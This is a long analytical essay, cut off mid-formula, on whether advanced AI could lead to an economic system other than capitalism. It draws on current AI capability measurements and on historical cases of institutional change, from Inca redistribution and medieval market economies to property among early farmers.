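# Could economic systems other than capitalism emerge after advanced AI? The evidence from past institutional change

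## What makes an economy capitalist, and what would count as an alternative

Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners hold most productive assets, most workers earn wages, and prices and profit guide most production. It is now close to universal. The economist Branko Milanović argues in *Capitalism, Alone* (2019) that the whole world has become capitalist for the first time. According to a review in *American Affairs*, he means that no significant area still relies mainly on hunting and gathering, slavery, serfdom or communism. Each of these systems once organised the work of large populations, so capitalism's near-universal spread is recent.

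Most people in a capitalist economy own little that earns an income. They live on their own wages, a relative's wages, or pensions and benefits that depend heavily on taxes on work. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could do nearly everything people are now paid to do, these sources of income would shrink or disappear, and owners would lose their main reason for dealing with workers. Production might continue under the present rules or under different ones. Earlier changes of economic system offer some evidence about which to expect, but using it requires a way to tell one system from another.

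### Three features of an economic system

Scholars disagree about how to define capitalism, and about whether to define it at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) lists features that many people have in mind, including private ownership of productive assets, labour hired for money wages, markets that allocate resources, and production for profit, but notes that each of these has existed for a very long time. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson writes in La Vie des idées (2015) that, on a loose definition, capitalism is up to five thousand years old and was well established in ancient Greece, Rome and China. A useful definition therefore has to require several features at once.

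Three features are enough to distinguish capitalism from its alternatives. The first is ownership, meaning who holds the land, buildings, machines, software and other assets that production needs. The second is coordination, meaning what determines which goods get made, in what amounts and by whom. Between capitalist firms, prices and expected profit mostly determine this, although managers give instructions inside each firm. Under central planning, an authority's instructions replace market exchange between firms as well. The third is labour, meaning the terms on which people work, whether for wages, as a duty to a lord, as slaves, as members of a household or as co-owners. According to Open Letters Review's *Capitalism, Alone by Branko Milanovic*, Milanović's definition has much the same three parts, which he credits to Karl Marx and Max Weber.

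A market economy differs from capitalism, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. In a market economy, land, labour and capital, like finished goods, go mainly to whoever buys or rents them. Economists call the markets for these three inputs factor markets. A district with a busy weekly trade in cloth and grain is not a market economy if its land passes only by inheritance and its farmers may not leave. A market economy also doesn't have to be capitalist. If public funds owned most companies, and the companies still hired workers, rented land and competed for profit, factor markets would still allocate the inputs, but most productive assets would no longer be private.

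A change of system, unlike a reform, alters at least one of these features for most of the economy. A larger welfare state is a reform because it redistributes income while private owners keep their assets, firms still pursue profit and workers still work for wages. The boundary is a matter of degree, and a country can cross it slowly. For example, a state fund that bought 2 per cent of all company shares every year would own a majority of them in the twenty-sixth year.

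Whether a proposal would reform capitalism or replace it can also depend on the technology of the time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) calls for an economy that puts human wellbeing and the environment ahead of growth. Two of the measures it discusses, a wealth tax and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), are reforms by this test. The paper also proposes treating AI as a commons, which is harder to place. If that means shared ownership, most productive assets would stay in private hands while AI is one asset among many. Once AI and robots did nearly all the work, they would make up a large part of all productive assets, and the same measure could change the system.

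### Hard cases

| Case | Who owns productive assets | What coordinates activity | How labour is obtained | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging band | The band shares its territory; individuals keep their tools | Custom, sharing and discussion | Kinship and mutual obligation | Not capitalist, and not a market economy |
| Medieval manor | The lord, subject to peasants' customary rights | Custom and the lord's orders, with some sales | Serfs owe work or part of their product | Not capitalist |
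| Soviet Union | The state | Central planning | Wages from state employers | Not capitalist, though it shares one feature |
| Worker-run firm selling in markets | Its members | Prices outside the firm, members' decisions inside | Members work and share the earnings | An exception within capitalism; an alternative if most firms were like it |
| Norway | Mostly private owners, with large state holdings | Prices and profit, with high taxes and wide public services | Wages | Capitalist, with extensive reforms |
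| Private machines do all the work | Private owners | Prices and profit | No human labour | Disputed |

Norway is hard to classify because its state owns so much, including big stakes in major companies and a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that helps pay for public spending. But private firms that hire for wages and sell for profit still do most of the country's business. Milanović also allows for large differences in the state's role within capitalism, treating the United States and China as the leaders of two kinds, "liberal meritocratic" and "political".

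The Soviet Union is a more contentious case. An essay in Common Dreams (2019) defines capitalism by how the workplace is organised: employers buy workers' labour power, combine it with means of production they own, and keep what remains after paying wages and replacing what production used up. The employers may be private individuals or state officials, and planning may replace markets. On that definition, Soviet industry was a form of state capitalism. The definition usefully draws attention to who gives orders at work and who keeps the surplus, but it puts an economy that abolished most private firms in the same class as the economies it set out to replace.

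### An economy of privately owned machines

In the last case in the table, private shareholders own the data centres, robots, mines and farms. Machines do the designing, building, transport and repair. Firms buy from one another at market prices and compete for profit as they do now. Nobody earns a wage, so people live on dividends, rents, state payments or gifts, or have no income.

Since about the 1920s, "capitalism" has most often meant private property in the means of production together with market exchange, and in that sense the machine economy is plainly capitalist. It is also capitalist under the economist Joseph Schumpeter's description of capitalism as "creative destruction", the continual replacement of old firms and methods by new ones. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) treats AI as the latest wave of this process. Under the workplace definition, however, the machine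 economy is not capitalist, because it has no employees and therefore lacks the relation between employer and employee that defines the system. The Soviet Union was capitalist under the workplace definition but not under the private-property one.

Counting machines as workers would not preserve the labour feature of capitalism, although Zeytoon-Nejad describes AI as "synthetic labor" as well as capital. A firm that wants a machine's work buys the machine or rents it from another owner. The machine cannot quit or bargain, and it has no wage to spend. The labour market would therefore become part of the market for capital. Land and capital would still be bought and sold, so the economy would remain a market economy even if it were no longer capitalist.

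On the three-feature definition, this is a change of system, because labour changes even though ownership and coordination stay the same. This result is reasonable, because if private property, trade for profit and wage labour are each ancient, then their combination set modern capitalism apart, and this economy no longer combines them. The best objection is that competition for profit drives investment and innovation, and that this would continue. It probably would, and firms might choose their products and suppliers much as they do now. But the change would matter a great deal to people without assets, because wages are the main way income reaches them, and private ownership and market prices do not by themselves provide another. Firms could still sell to owners, to each other and to anyone the state paid, and would make what those customers wanted.

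### Advanced AI and the systems of late 2026

Advanced AI here means AI, with robots where needed, that can do nearly all economically useful human work at competitive cost. This definition requires more than the usual idea of artificial general intelligence, which O'Neill and colleagues define as a system able to learn and carry out nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Caring for a patient or wiring a house also requires physical work, and a robot that could do either for ten times a person's pay would displace few people. A robot may also be affordable before it can do the whole job. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing robots, estimates its machine could pay for itself in about 18 months, but that the company's general manager says such robots still cannot run an entire production flow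 without people.

Current AI systems are strong at software and other work that a computer can check, weaker at judgement, and weakest at physical work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Most of the tasks are software work with checkable answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, a 2025 model, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks gave no reliable measurements above 16 hours. In an update on 20 November with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, agents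 finish 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, by the company's figures in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. METR cautions that success at even long tasks does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. When models were asked to design new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and about 30 per cent went into real-world work, by the industry estimates in Sellers (2026), *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. Each deployment that Sellers describes covers one task in one controlled area. In 30 unfamiliar homes, robots from the company Figure finished 56 per cent of their trials at chores such as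 folding towels and making beds, according to Salvador (2026), *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

Analysts disagree about how fast the remaining gap will close. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole staff of human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, counters that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Neither analysis covers physical work such as nursing or plumbing. A 2023 survey of computer scientists, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, asked about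 all cognitive and physical tasks, and respondents put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every one of them by 2047. The survey is old for this field, and other forecasts have since moved to earlier dates.

Some effect on hiring is already visible. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) compared 34.8 million job postings by listed American firms with each firm's exposure to AI agents, inferred from how its share price moved with the use of such agents. In the six months after the release of one much more capable coding agent, firms one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73 per cent lower growth in postings. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. This is only early evidence of weaker demand for some workers, since postings are not employment and share prices measure exposure indirectly. Weaker demand is also a long way from an economy that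 does not need those workers.

### The argument for a possible change of system

The case for thinking that something other than capitalism could follow advanced AI has four premises:

1. Market economies arose from particular histories and were not bound to arise.
2. Past changes in what production required, and in who was needed for it, reshaped economic institutions, that is, the lasting and enforced rules about who owns, works, decides and receives.
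3. Advanced AI would change both what production requires and who is needed for it.
4. Nothing known would stop institutions from changing again.

The first premise is a response to the objection that every economy eventually ends up with markets, so any departure would be temporary. The second is a causal claim. Supporting it requires cases in which production changed and the rules followed, and an explanation for why the same shock led to different rules in different places. The third is close to true by definition, because an economy run by advanced AI would use chips, energy and land in place of human labor, and most people would no longer be needed as workers. It remains uncertain whether and when such AI will exist.

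The fourth premise is the most open to challenge because it rests on the failure to find a barrier, which is good evidence only if people have looked in the right places. There are at least two serious candidates for such a barrier. A planner without markets may be unable to allocate resources well, which would rule out one large family of alternatives. Owners who no longer depended on human workers, soldiers and police might also be able to keep the existing rules in force permanently, a condition that writers on the long-term future call lock-in.

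Even if all four premises hold, they support only the conclusion that another system is possible. Whether one is likely depends on who would gain from it and whether they would have the power to bring it about at the time. Whether it is desirable depends on how people would live under it and on what one values. Discussions of AI often fail to separate these questions. O'Neill and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers, with mass unemployment and a huge rise in profits, and then adds: "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." His prediction depends on present rules of ownership lasting. Someone could share his complaint about those rules and still think they are very unlikely to change. Someone could also think a change likely and dread it, since the alternatives to capitalism include serfdom.

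## Where market economies came from, and whether they had to

Most known societies have bought and sold some goods, but few have allocated most of their land, labour and capital through markets. The first premise of the argument concerns those few. Writers on the origin of market economies make four claims that are easy to confuse: that these economies were inevitable, that they evolved without a designer, that governments made them deliberately, and that they depended on circumstances that might never have occurred.

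Market economies cannot have been both inevitable and dependent on circumstances, but either could be true whether they evolved or were deliberately made. A path across a field forms without a planner, and one is almost certain to form if the field lies between a village and its well. A government may also create something deliberately but have little choice about it, for instance when it copies a rival's institutions for fear of losing the next war. The same market can even be partly evolved and partly designed. Nobody decides the price of wheat land, but a legislature may have passed the law that lets its owner sell it.

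### Accidents, laws and advantages

The economist Friedrich Hayek is the best-known defender of the view that markets evolved without a designer, an idea now usually called spontaneous order. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is mainly about how prices pass on knowledge that no planner could collect, and it discusses the origins of markets only briefly. Hayek writes that people learned to use the price system after they had "stumbled upon it without understanding it", much as they learned to use language. Had they missed it, they might have developed "some other, altogether different, type of civilization", perhaps one resembling a termite colony. He therefore treats the origin of markets as undesigned and dependent on luck, and does not claim that they had to appear. He does claim that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain valued features of the existing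 system, above all people's freedom to choose their own pursuits, but this concerns only what people had invented by 1945. His account also leaves a large gap, because an accident explains neither where nor when factor markets appeared.

A year earlier, the economic historian Karl Polanyi had emphasised the role of governments. In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) argued that land, labour and money differ from cloth or grain because nobody produces them to sell. Land is part of nature, labour is part of a person's life, and money is a token that states and banks issue. Turning them into things for sale took legislation. For example, England's Poor Law of 1834 set out to end parish support for able-bodied people outside the workhouse, which left them dependent on wages, and Polanyi dates the country's competitive labour market from it. An essay in The New York Review of Books summarises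 his general argument that market society could exist only because governments defined property rights and the terms of labour, trade and finance. Polanyi wrote that "laissez-faire was planned", whereas he saw measures to protect people from the market as spontaneous, according to Wikipedia's *The Great Transformation (book)*.

Hayek and Polanyi disagree less about the origins of market economies than their politics suggest. Hayek describes how prices coordinate people once they can trade, and Polanyi describes who made land and labour tradable, so they can both be right. Polanyi's account makes market economies look more optional than Hayek's does, since a parliament that passes a law could have rejected it. But its members may have been responding to pressures that would have produced similar laws elsewhere, so market economies could still have been inevitable even if they were created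 deliberately.

The sociologist Talcott Parsons came closest to arguing for it. *Evolutionary Universals in Society* (Parsons 1964) defines an evolutionary universal as a development so useful for further evolution that different systems are likely to "hit upon" it separately. His biological example is vision, which evolved independently in molluscs, insects and vertebrates. His social examples include money and markets, bureaucracy, and general systems of law. He explains the advantage of money and markets by comparing ways to obtain labour and materials. A ruler can requisition them, which requires threats, or appeal to loyalty, in which case people may answer that their families come first. Buying them avoids both problems.

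Parsons qualifies the argument heavily. Societies that lack a universal can survive in a "niche", although he expects those that restrict markets too drastically to fall behind in the long run. Large-scale markets are precarious because they need political protection, and rulers who can take resources have short-term reasons not to provide it. He treats the free sale of labour as a further step beyond trade in goods, and the widespread sale of land as a late development with very few exceptions. His case is therefore much stronger for markets in goods than for markets in labour and land. Critics also call the theory untestable, according to Encyclopedia.com's *evolutionary universals*. Their objection is understandable, because the theory can count the collapse of a society without markets as confirmation and explain its survival by saying it found a niche.

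Part of the advantage that Parsons describes would disappear if machines did the work. Paying people is often easier than commanding them because they resist orders and have other commitments, such as family and faith. Robots that reliably followed instructions would have no such commitments, so a state or company that owned a million of them could assign them to tasks without paying anyone to agree. The owner would still have to decide which tasks mattered most, and prices might help with that, so Hayek's reason for using markets would remain.

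### Capitalism as an English peculiarity

In *The Agrarian Origins of Capitalism*, Ellen Meiksins Wood, a historian of political thought, argues that capitalism depended on particular circumstances. She objects to histories in which capitalism was already present wherever people traded and only needed obstacles removed. Merchants had bought goods at low prices and sold them at higher ones for millennia without changing how most people produced food. Wood asks instead how both the people who worked the land and the people who lived off their work came to depend on markets to survive.

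Her answer begins with how landlords made their money. In sixteenth-century France, peasants still held most of the land, and lords and royal officials took part of their output through taxes, legal privileges and force. English landlords had weaker powers of this kind because the state was more centralised, but they owned an unusually large share of the land and rented it to tenants. A growing number of rents followed market conditions instead of custom. A tenant who could not pay the going rate could lose the farm to someone who could, so tenants had to cut costs and raise output just to keep their farms. Successful farmers expanded, and many of the others ended up working for wages.

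In this account, competition came before mass wage labour. Wood accepts that people who lived entirely on wages were still very much a minority in seventeenth-century England. On the definition used here, England was not yet capitalist then, although access to much of its land already depended on a market. Wood replies to this kind of objection that the label matters less than the pressure to compete, which already set England apart.

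Wood supports the argument with population figures. London grew from about 60,000 inhabitants in the 1520s to 575,000 in 1700. By 1850 about 40.8 per cent of people in England and Wales lived in towns, compared with 14.4 per cent in France. English farms must have fed unusually many people who did not farm, or earned enough to help pay for imported food. But the figures do not isolate the cause, and critics have proposed others. In *A Response to Critics on Capitalist Origins*, Wood answers Christopher McAuley, who accuses her of understating the role of imperialism and of non-European peoples.

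Wood concludes that capitalism was "a late and localized product of very specific historical conditions". She also thinks that without English capitalism there would probably have been no capitalism anywhere, because English competition forced other countries to develop along similar lines. So an institution may arise largely by accident and still become very hard to avoid once one powerful country has adopted it.

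### The Inca empire

The Inca empire is evidence that large, complicated societies can do without market economies. In roughly a century before the Spanish conquest of the 1530s, the Incas brought several million people in the Andes under one government, without coinage. Households farmed land held through their communities and owed the state turns of labour on its fields, roads and buildings and in its armies. Officials stored the produce and used it to feed workers and soldiers. Communities also settled some of their members at other altitudes, so a highland village could get maize or coca without buying it. The anthropologist John Murra called this pattern a vertical archipelago. MapAspects' *Evidence for barter, markets, and marketplaces in the Andes* quotes Garcilaso de la Vega, whose mother was an Inca noblewoman, as writing in 1609 that people neither bought nor sold because they thought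 it needless.

Specialists disagree about how accurate this picture is. Beyers (2001), in *Directions in Ethnohistorical Research on the Inca State and Economy*, recounts that Polanyi had already counted the Incas among the peoples who lived by reciprocity and redistribution, and that Murra began his research on the Inca economy under Polanyi's influence. Murra's findings are therefore not a fully independent test of Polanyi's ideas. Hirth and Pillsbury, in *Redistribution and markets in Andean South America*, argue that a model of centralised, noncommercial distribution misses much of the variation across the empire, and that marketplaces probably existed in the Andes at various times.

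Some of the best evidence for trade comes from the edges of the Inca empire. In highland Ecuador, a class of merchants called the *mindaláes* met in fixed markets and controlled trade in cotton, coca and salt before the Incas arrived, according to MapAspects' *Ecuadorian highlands*. Spanish settlers later founded their own markets, which makes it harder to judge how important the earlier ones had been. On the coast, Francisco Pizarro's expedition met a loaded trading raft several years before the invasion. But no one has firmly linked the coastal traders of Chincha to marketplaces, according to the anthropologist LaLone, as cited in MapAspects' *Merchants in the Andes*. Even Murra titled one of the lectures in *Reciprocity and Redistribution in Andean Civilizations* (2019) "The Inca Attempt to Destroy the Markets", which presupposes that markets existed.

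This evidence undermines the claim that the Incas had no markets. It is much weaker evidence that they had a market economy, because merchants could trade salt and coca in a country where land and labour were not for sale. The Inca case is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that any large state needs markets for land and labour, but it is a poor guide to what a modern economy needs, since the Incas produced far fewer kinds of goods. We also can't tell how long such a system would have lasted, because the empire was still young when epidemics, civil war and Spanish soldiers destroyed it. Its defeat is weak evidence that its economy put it at a disadvantage.

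### Market economies that declined

The historian Bas van Bavel argues that market economies are not permanent once they arise, which is a separate question from whether they had to arise. *The Invisible Hand?* (2016) follows three of them in detail: Iraq between 500 and 1100, northern and central Italy between 1000 and 1500, and the Low Countries between 1100 and 1800. *Power concentration and state capture* (2019), his later summary for the United Nations, counts nine certain cases and two possible ones. The certain cases include Roman Italy and the lower Yangtze region under China's Song dynasty, but only six of the nine have enough data to study well. His definition of a market economy is as strict as the one used here.

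These cases contradict Polanyi's belief that factor markets barely existed before the nineteenth century. They also raise a difficulty for Wood. The economist Jared Rubin, reviewing the book, notes that markets in land and land leases contributed to growth in early Islamic Iraq, centuries before English tenants began to compete for farms. Wood could answer that Iraqi landowners still relied on force. *Factor markets in early Islamic Iraq, c. 600-1100 AD* (van Bavel, Campopiano and Dijkman, 2014) gives this answer some support, finding that coercion remained more pronounced in the countryside than in the towns.

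Van Bavel proposes a feedback loop that starts with relative equality. Ordinary people first use revolts and associations, such as guilds and village commons, to weaken the hold of lords and win the freedom to decide how to use or sell their own land and labour. When markets for land, labour and capital open, many people can therefore use them. Land and workers move to more productive uses, the economy grows, and the gains are fairly widespread. Over time some owners do better than others and buy more land and capital, which earn them the income to buy still more. In Italy and the Low Countries, urban elites eventually acquired most of the surrounding countryside.

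The same process then undermines growth. Most people's purchasing power stagnates, so investment in farms and workshops becomes less profitable, and the rich move their money into finance and loans to the state. They gain influence over the rules as creditors and office-holders, and over 100 to 150 years they make the markets less open to everyone else. Productive investment falls and coercion returns. In Van Bavel's example from coastal Flanders, absentee investors accumulated the land between the fourteenth and sixteenth centuries. They spent less on flood protection and accepted a higher risk of flooding, which fell mainly on the people who still lived there.

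The main measure of this concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has all of it. Van Bavel reports values of 0.85 or more for his three main cases, citing figures for Florence in 1427 and Amsterdam in 1630. According to Rubin (2018), the book's estimate for tenth-century Iraq is 0.99. A society would reach that value if 1% of its people owned all the wealth in equal shares.

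It would be unwise to rely on a figure as precise as 0.99. Rubin, who finds the theory persuasive, says the evidence for Iraq is scantier than for the other cases. Rezakhani and Morony (2014), in *Markets for land, labour and capital in late antique Iraq, AD 200-700*, lack direct evidence of how factor markets worked in the centuries just before Islamic rule, so they rely on the Talmud and a Persian law book. The problem extends well beyond Iraq. Fochesato and Bowles (2026), in *Accounting for uncertainty and bias in archaeological and historical evidence*, examined wealth data from 431 sites and dates and warn that the uncertainty in such estimates is substantial and usually unknown. Tenth-century Iraq may well have been extremely unequal, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that it was more unequal than Florence.

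The causal link in Iraq is weaker still. In 2014, van Bavel and colleagues presented as a hypothesis the claim that new elites had caused the decline of the markets that enriched them. The timing is also uncertain. Shatzmiller (2011), in *Economic Performance and Economic Growth in the Early Islamic World*, finds growth in the Caliphate's economy from about 750 to about 1100, whereas van Bavel's table puts the end of Iraq's market economy around 1000. The Caliphate was much larger than Iraq, so they could both be right, but evidence of growth elsewhere does not support a theory about Iraqi decline.

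### What caused the declines

The data for the Dutch case are better, but they fit the theory badly. Van Bavel places the start of Dutch decline only a few decades into the seventeenth century. In *Inevitable decline?*, the historian Peer Vries (2017) points to estimates of Holland's national income that kept rising through the eighteenth century, especially in its second half, and to growth in physical capital per person after 1720. He also complains that van Bavel never strictly defines decline and often leaves unclear whether elites' behaviour caused it or responded to it. For example, merchants might lend to the state because new canals have already stopped being profitable.

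Vries prefers a different explanation for the decline. Before the widespread use of fossil fuels, economies grew mainly by specialising and by moving workers into better-paid activities, and each further step added less growth. Wars, trade barriers and foreign competition explain the rest of the decline. On this view, the three economies would have stagnated even if wealth had been equally distributed. Vries still thinks that factor markets very probably produce inequality, and that inequality harms both markets and the wider economy. But he rejects the claims that this is inevitable and that it explains most of the decline.

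In a review of *The Invisible Hand?*, Fynn-Paul (2018) applied its model to medieval Catalonia, the region he knows best, and found that it partly fit. Markets in land and capital grew and wealth rose, but by the end of the fifteenth century the markets had shrunk and people were less free. However, he found no revolution at the start, because the Crown, for its own benefit, had helped merchants escape the control of nobles and clergy. He also thinks returns fell first, as the market matured, and that this let a powerful few take over local institutions.

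Market economies may not be permanent, even though the causes of their decline are disputed. Fynn-Paul rejects van Bavel's explanation but agrees that Catalan factor markets grew and then receded. Rubin agrees that Iraq had begun to fall behind well before the Mongols invaded in 1258. If they are right, market economies have receded before, whether because of greed, diminishing returns or both.

Britain shows that concentration need not continue to the end of the loop. The richest 1 per cent owned almost 70 per cent of Britain's wealth by the First World War, yet real wages in England more than doubled between the 1860s and the 1920s. Van Bavel attributes the higher wages mainly to workers' organisations and the threat of revolution. After advanced AI, owners could still use the income from their assets to buy more assets, but workers whom nobody needed to hire would have much less power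 to interrupt the concentration of wealth.

### A tendency towards markets

Van Bavel's list of cases can also support the opposite conclusion. If societies in Mesopotamia, Italy, China and north-western Europe all developed factor markets, chance is an unlikely explanation, and markets begin to resemble Parsons's example of eyes. But there were fewer than nine independent origins. Trade, migration and investment connected Italy, the Low Countries, England and the northern United States. The economist Giovanni Arrighi, whose work Vries discusses, describes how the elites of one commercial centre helped finance the next. The Yangtze region is better evidence of a separate origin.

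Van Bavel's cases also shared conditions that many societies lacked. By his account, factor markets came to dominate only where people were already fairly prosperous, had well-developed trade in goods, and had working ways to allocate land and labour without markets. This is good evidence of a tendency under those conditions, but it does not show that every society was heading towards them.

A more serious difficulty for the first premise is that the recent market economies did not decline as Iraq's did. Rubin observes that the Dutch Republic, England and the United States played a huge part in creating the modern economy and are still rich, and that some of their growth spread abroad and helped lift billions of people out of poverty. Vries cites a 2014 ranking of human development, adjusted for inequality, in which the Netherlands came second in the world, some four centuries after its supposed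 decline began. Continuous innovation may have removed the limits that stopped earlier market economies. If so, medieval reversals are a poor guide to whether an industrial market economy would reverse.

These objections are compatible with a weaker kind of inevitability. No particular society had to develop a market economy, but given enough societies and enough time, one probably would. If it then became richer and stronger than its neighbours, they would have to imitate it or risk defeat. Wood's account of how capitalism spread from England has this form, even though she denies that its origin was natural or inevitable.

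The pressure on countries to imitate market economies depends on those economies producing more, and a change in technology could remove that advantage. English farming gained its lead by getting more food from each worker. An economy run by advanced AI would need few workers, so countries would compete instead on how well they used machines, energy and land. If markets still allocated these resources better than any alternative, a country that abandoned markets would fall behind, even if they first arose by accident. Competition between countries would no longer favour a market economy if planning or shared ownership worked equally well.

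## How farming and the plough changed ownership

Technological determinism about property is the claim that methods of production determine who owns what. If it is true, advanced AI would eventually bring new rules of ownership, and politics could only speed them up or delay them. If production has no influence on ownership, the second premise of the argument fails. Two changes in how people produced food provide tests. People first adopted farming about 11,500 years ago, and some later replaced the hoe with an ox-drawn plough.

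### Marx's theory and Cohen's defence

Karl Marx stated the classic version in his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He distinguished productive forces, which include tools, materials, skills and knowledge, from relations of production, which determine who controls those forces and who works for whom. Marx held that the relations correspond to how far the forces have developed. The relations help the forces grow for a time, but later become "fetters" on further growth, and an era of social revolution begins. For example, guild rules that allowed each master only a few apprentices suited hand tools but hindered factories.

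Marx also thought that property relations affect technology, since competition makes capitalists invest in machines. This makes it unclear why technology should be the more fundamental of the two. The philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed an answer in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). In his reconstruction, property relations persist because they help people use and improve the productive forces. This is a functional explanation, which explains a thing by its useful effects, as when biologists explain birds' hollow bones by noting that light bones make flying easier. Cohen added that productive forces tend to grow, because people face scarcity and are intelligent enough to find ways of reducing it. When the forces outgrow one set of property relations, a more suitable set replaces it.

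The political theorist Jon Elster pressed the standard objection, that the useful effects of something don't explain why it exists unless a mechanism connects the two. Natural selection does this for birds' hollow bones, but property has no equally general mechanism. A lord whose serfs would produce more as free tenants may still prefer serfdom, because it secures his share. Cohen replied that we can have good evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. He was right in principle, but naturalists could compare thousands of species, and historians have only a few independent changes of economic system to compare. Competition between societies, which Parsons and Wood both describe, is one possible mechanism, but it would favour the arrangements that win wars, which are not always those that produce most.

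If Cohen's version is correct, a better method of production should come first, and property rules that suit it should follow reasonably soon.

### Property among the first farmers

In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, Bowles and Choi (2019) propose that some settled foragers recognised private possessions before farming, and that this made farming worth adopting. In the conventional account, people took up farming because it yielded more food for the same work, and private property followed. Bowles and Choi (2016) call this order of events "Marx-inspired" and reject it in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution*.

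Their main evidence is that early farming seems to have been a poor use of time. They compared 15 crops like those of the first farmers, grown without draft animals, with the wild foods of five foraging peoples. An hour of farming produced 63 per cent as many calories as an hour of foraging. Hunger is not an obvious motive, because the climate was improving and the population of the Levant had been steady or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began there. Also, at most a dozen or so populations took up farming independently, though a clearly better method should have caught on in many places. Australia had plenty of suitable land, but its people were still foraging when Europeans arrived.

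Bowles and Choi think the obstacle to farming was the foragers' custom of sharing food. Two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, once tried planting rice. Others in their group harvested it and shared it with everyone, and the two men gave up farming.

The model has two kinds of people. "Civics" share food equally and fight anyone who has refused to share in the past. "Bourgeois" keep what they produce and fight to defend it. They usually respect other people's possessions but challenge them with probability μ, which is high when ownership is unclear. Let v be the value of the food and c the cost of losing a fight, with c greater than v. Keeping one's own food then pays better than sharing it only if the proportion of the group already doing so is greater than

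b* = [v(1 − μ) + c(1 + μ)] / 2c

Suppose v is 1 and c is 2. If people contest ownership 80 per cent of the time, private property becomes worthwhile only once 95 per cent of the group respects it. If they contest it 20 per cent of the time, the threshold drops to 80 per cent. Someone who stops sharing alone only gets into fights, so private property can't spread one household at a time. Many people have to change at once, by chance or by agreement, which would explain why the change happened so rarely.

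About 11,700 years ago the climate became warmer and steadier, and more groups could settle where wild food was plentiful. A house, a grain store or a fishing net is easier to identify and defend than a roaming herd, so μ fell. Crops and tame animals are also easy to identify and defend, so where most people came to respect possessions, farmers had fewer fights over food. This could make up for the lower return on their work. Without such respect, farming would have been worse than foraging even at equal yields, because a farmer who lost the harvest also lost the seed and labour put into it.

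At Huaca Prieta, on the coast of Peru, families or individuals probably owned fishing nets and floats before people there began to grow lima beans and avocados. But private property did not always lead to farming. Some peoples in California had private boats, food stores and bead money, yet did not farm before Europeans came.

The claim about timing is the weakest part of the case, because possessions leave clearer traces than the rules about them. One of Bowles and Choi's examples is Abu Hureyra, a village on the Euphrates. *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* (Bowles and Fochesato, 2024) cites the excavators' evidence that families there had rights to their houses, but that evidence dates from when the villagers were already farming. At nearby Jerf el Ahmar, people first kept wild cereals in communal buildings, and private storage seems to have spread gradually, along with farming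 households. This fits another path that Bowles and Choi allow, in which a little private possession came first and then property and farming spread together. Bowles and Choi do not claim to have settled the question, and their calorie figures come from recent rather than ancient peoples.

Either path counts against a simple technological determinism, because in neither did a more productive method come first. But material conditions still mattered, because property rules changed where people began to live on things that were easier to own, and people could do that only where the climate and wild food supply let them settle.

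### Millennia of farming without lasting inequality

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, thought that farming produced more food than farmers needed and that an elite captured the surplus. Bowles and Fochesato tested whether inequality rose when farming began, using 185 estimates of wealth inequality in western Eurasia from the end of the last ice age to the Roman Empire. The estimates are based on the sizes of houses and storage areas, landholdings, and the value of goods buried with the dead. The average Gini coefficient is 0.355 for communities that farmed without ploughs and 0.307 for foragers. With only four foraging populations in the data, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Lasting high inequality began at least four thousand years after farming did.

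The delay was sometimes shorter. In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (2025), Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues measured about 47,000 dwellings at more than 1,100 sites around the world and found that lasting inequality typically came more than a millennium after people began to cultivate plants.

One reason for the delay is that land was plentiful, so owning a lot of it gave a family little power over its neighbours. Another is that people seem to have worked to prevent large fortunes. At Çatalhöyük, a large early village in what is now Turkey, a big millstone could last a century or more, but villagers smashed these stones when they abandoned a house so that no heir could use them. Two of the more elaborate houses burned down, possibly set alight by neighbours. The villagers had private food stores and still stayed fairly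 equal for centuries, so private possession alone did not produce a class of large owners.

### What the plough changed

A household with a plough and a pair of oxen could prepare between two and fifteen times as much land as one with hoes. But the oxen were expensive. In early Mesopotamia, a team working barley fields ate as much grain as farmers set aside for the next year's seed, and around the Mediterranean a team was worth keeping only on farms of about five hectares or more. Bowles and Fochesato infer that richer households adopted the plough first, acquired land from their neighbours, and then took on some of those neighbours as tenants or harvest workers.

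Their model shows why land became more valuable relative to labour even though each plough household used more of it. The value of an extra unit of land, divided by the value of an extra unit of labour, is

φ/(1 − φ) × (L + x)/(T + m)

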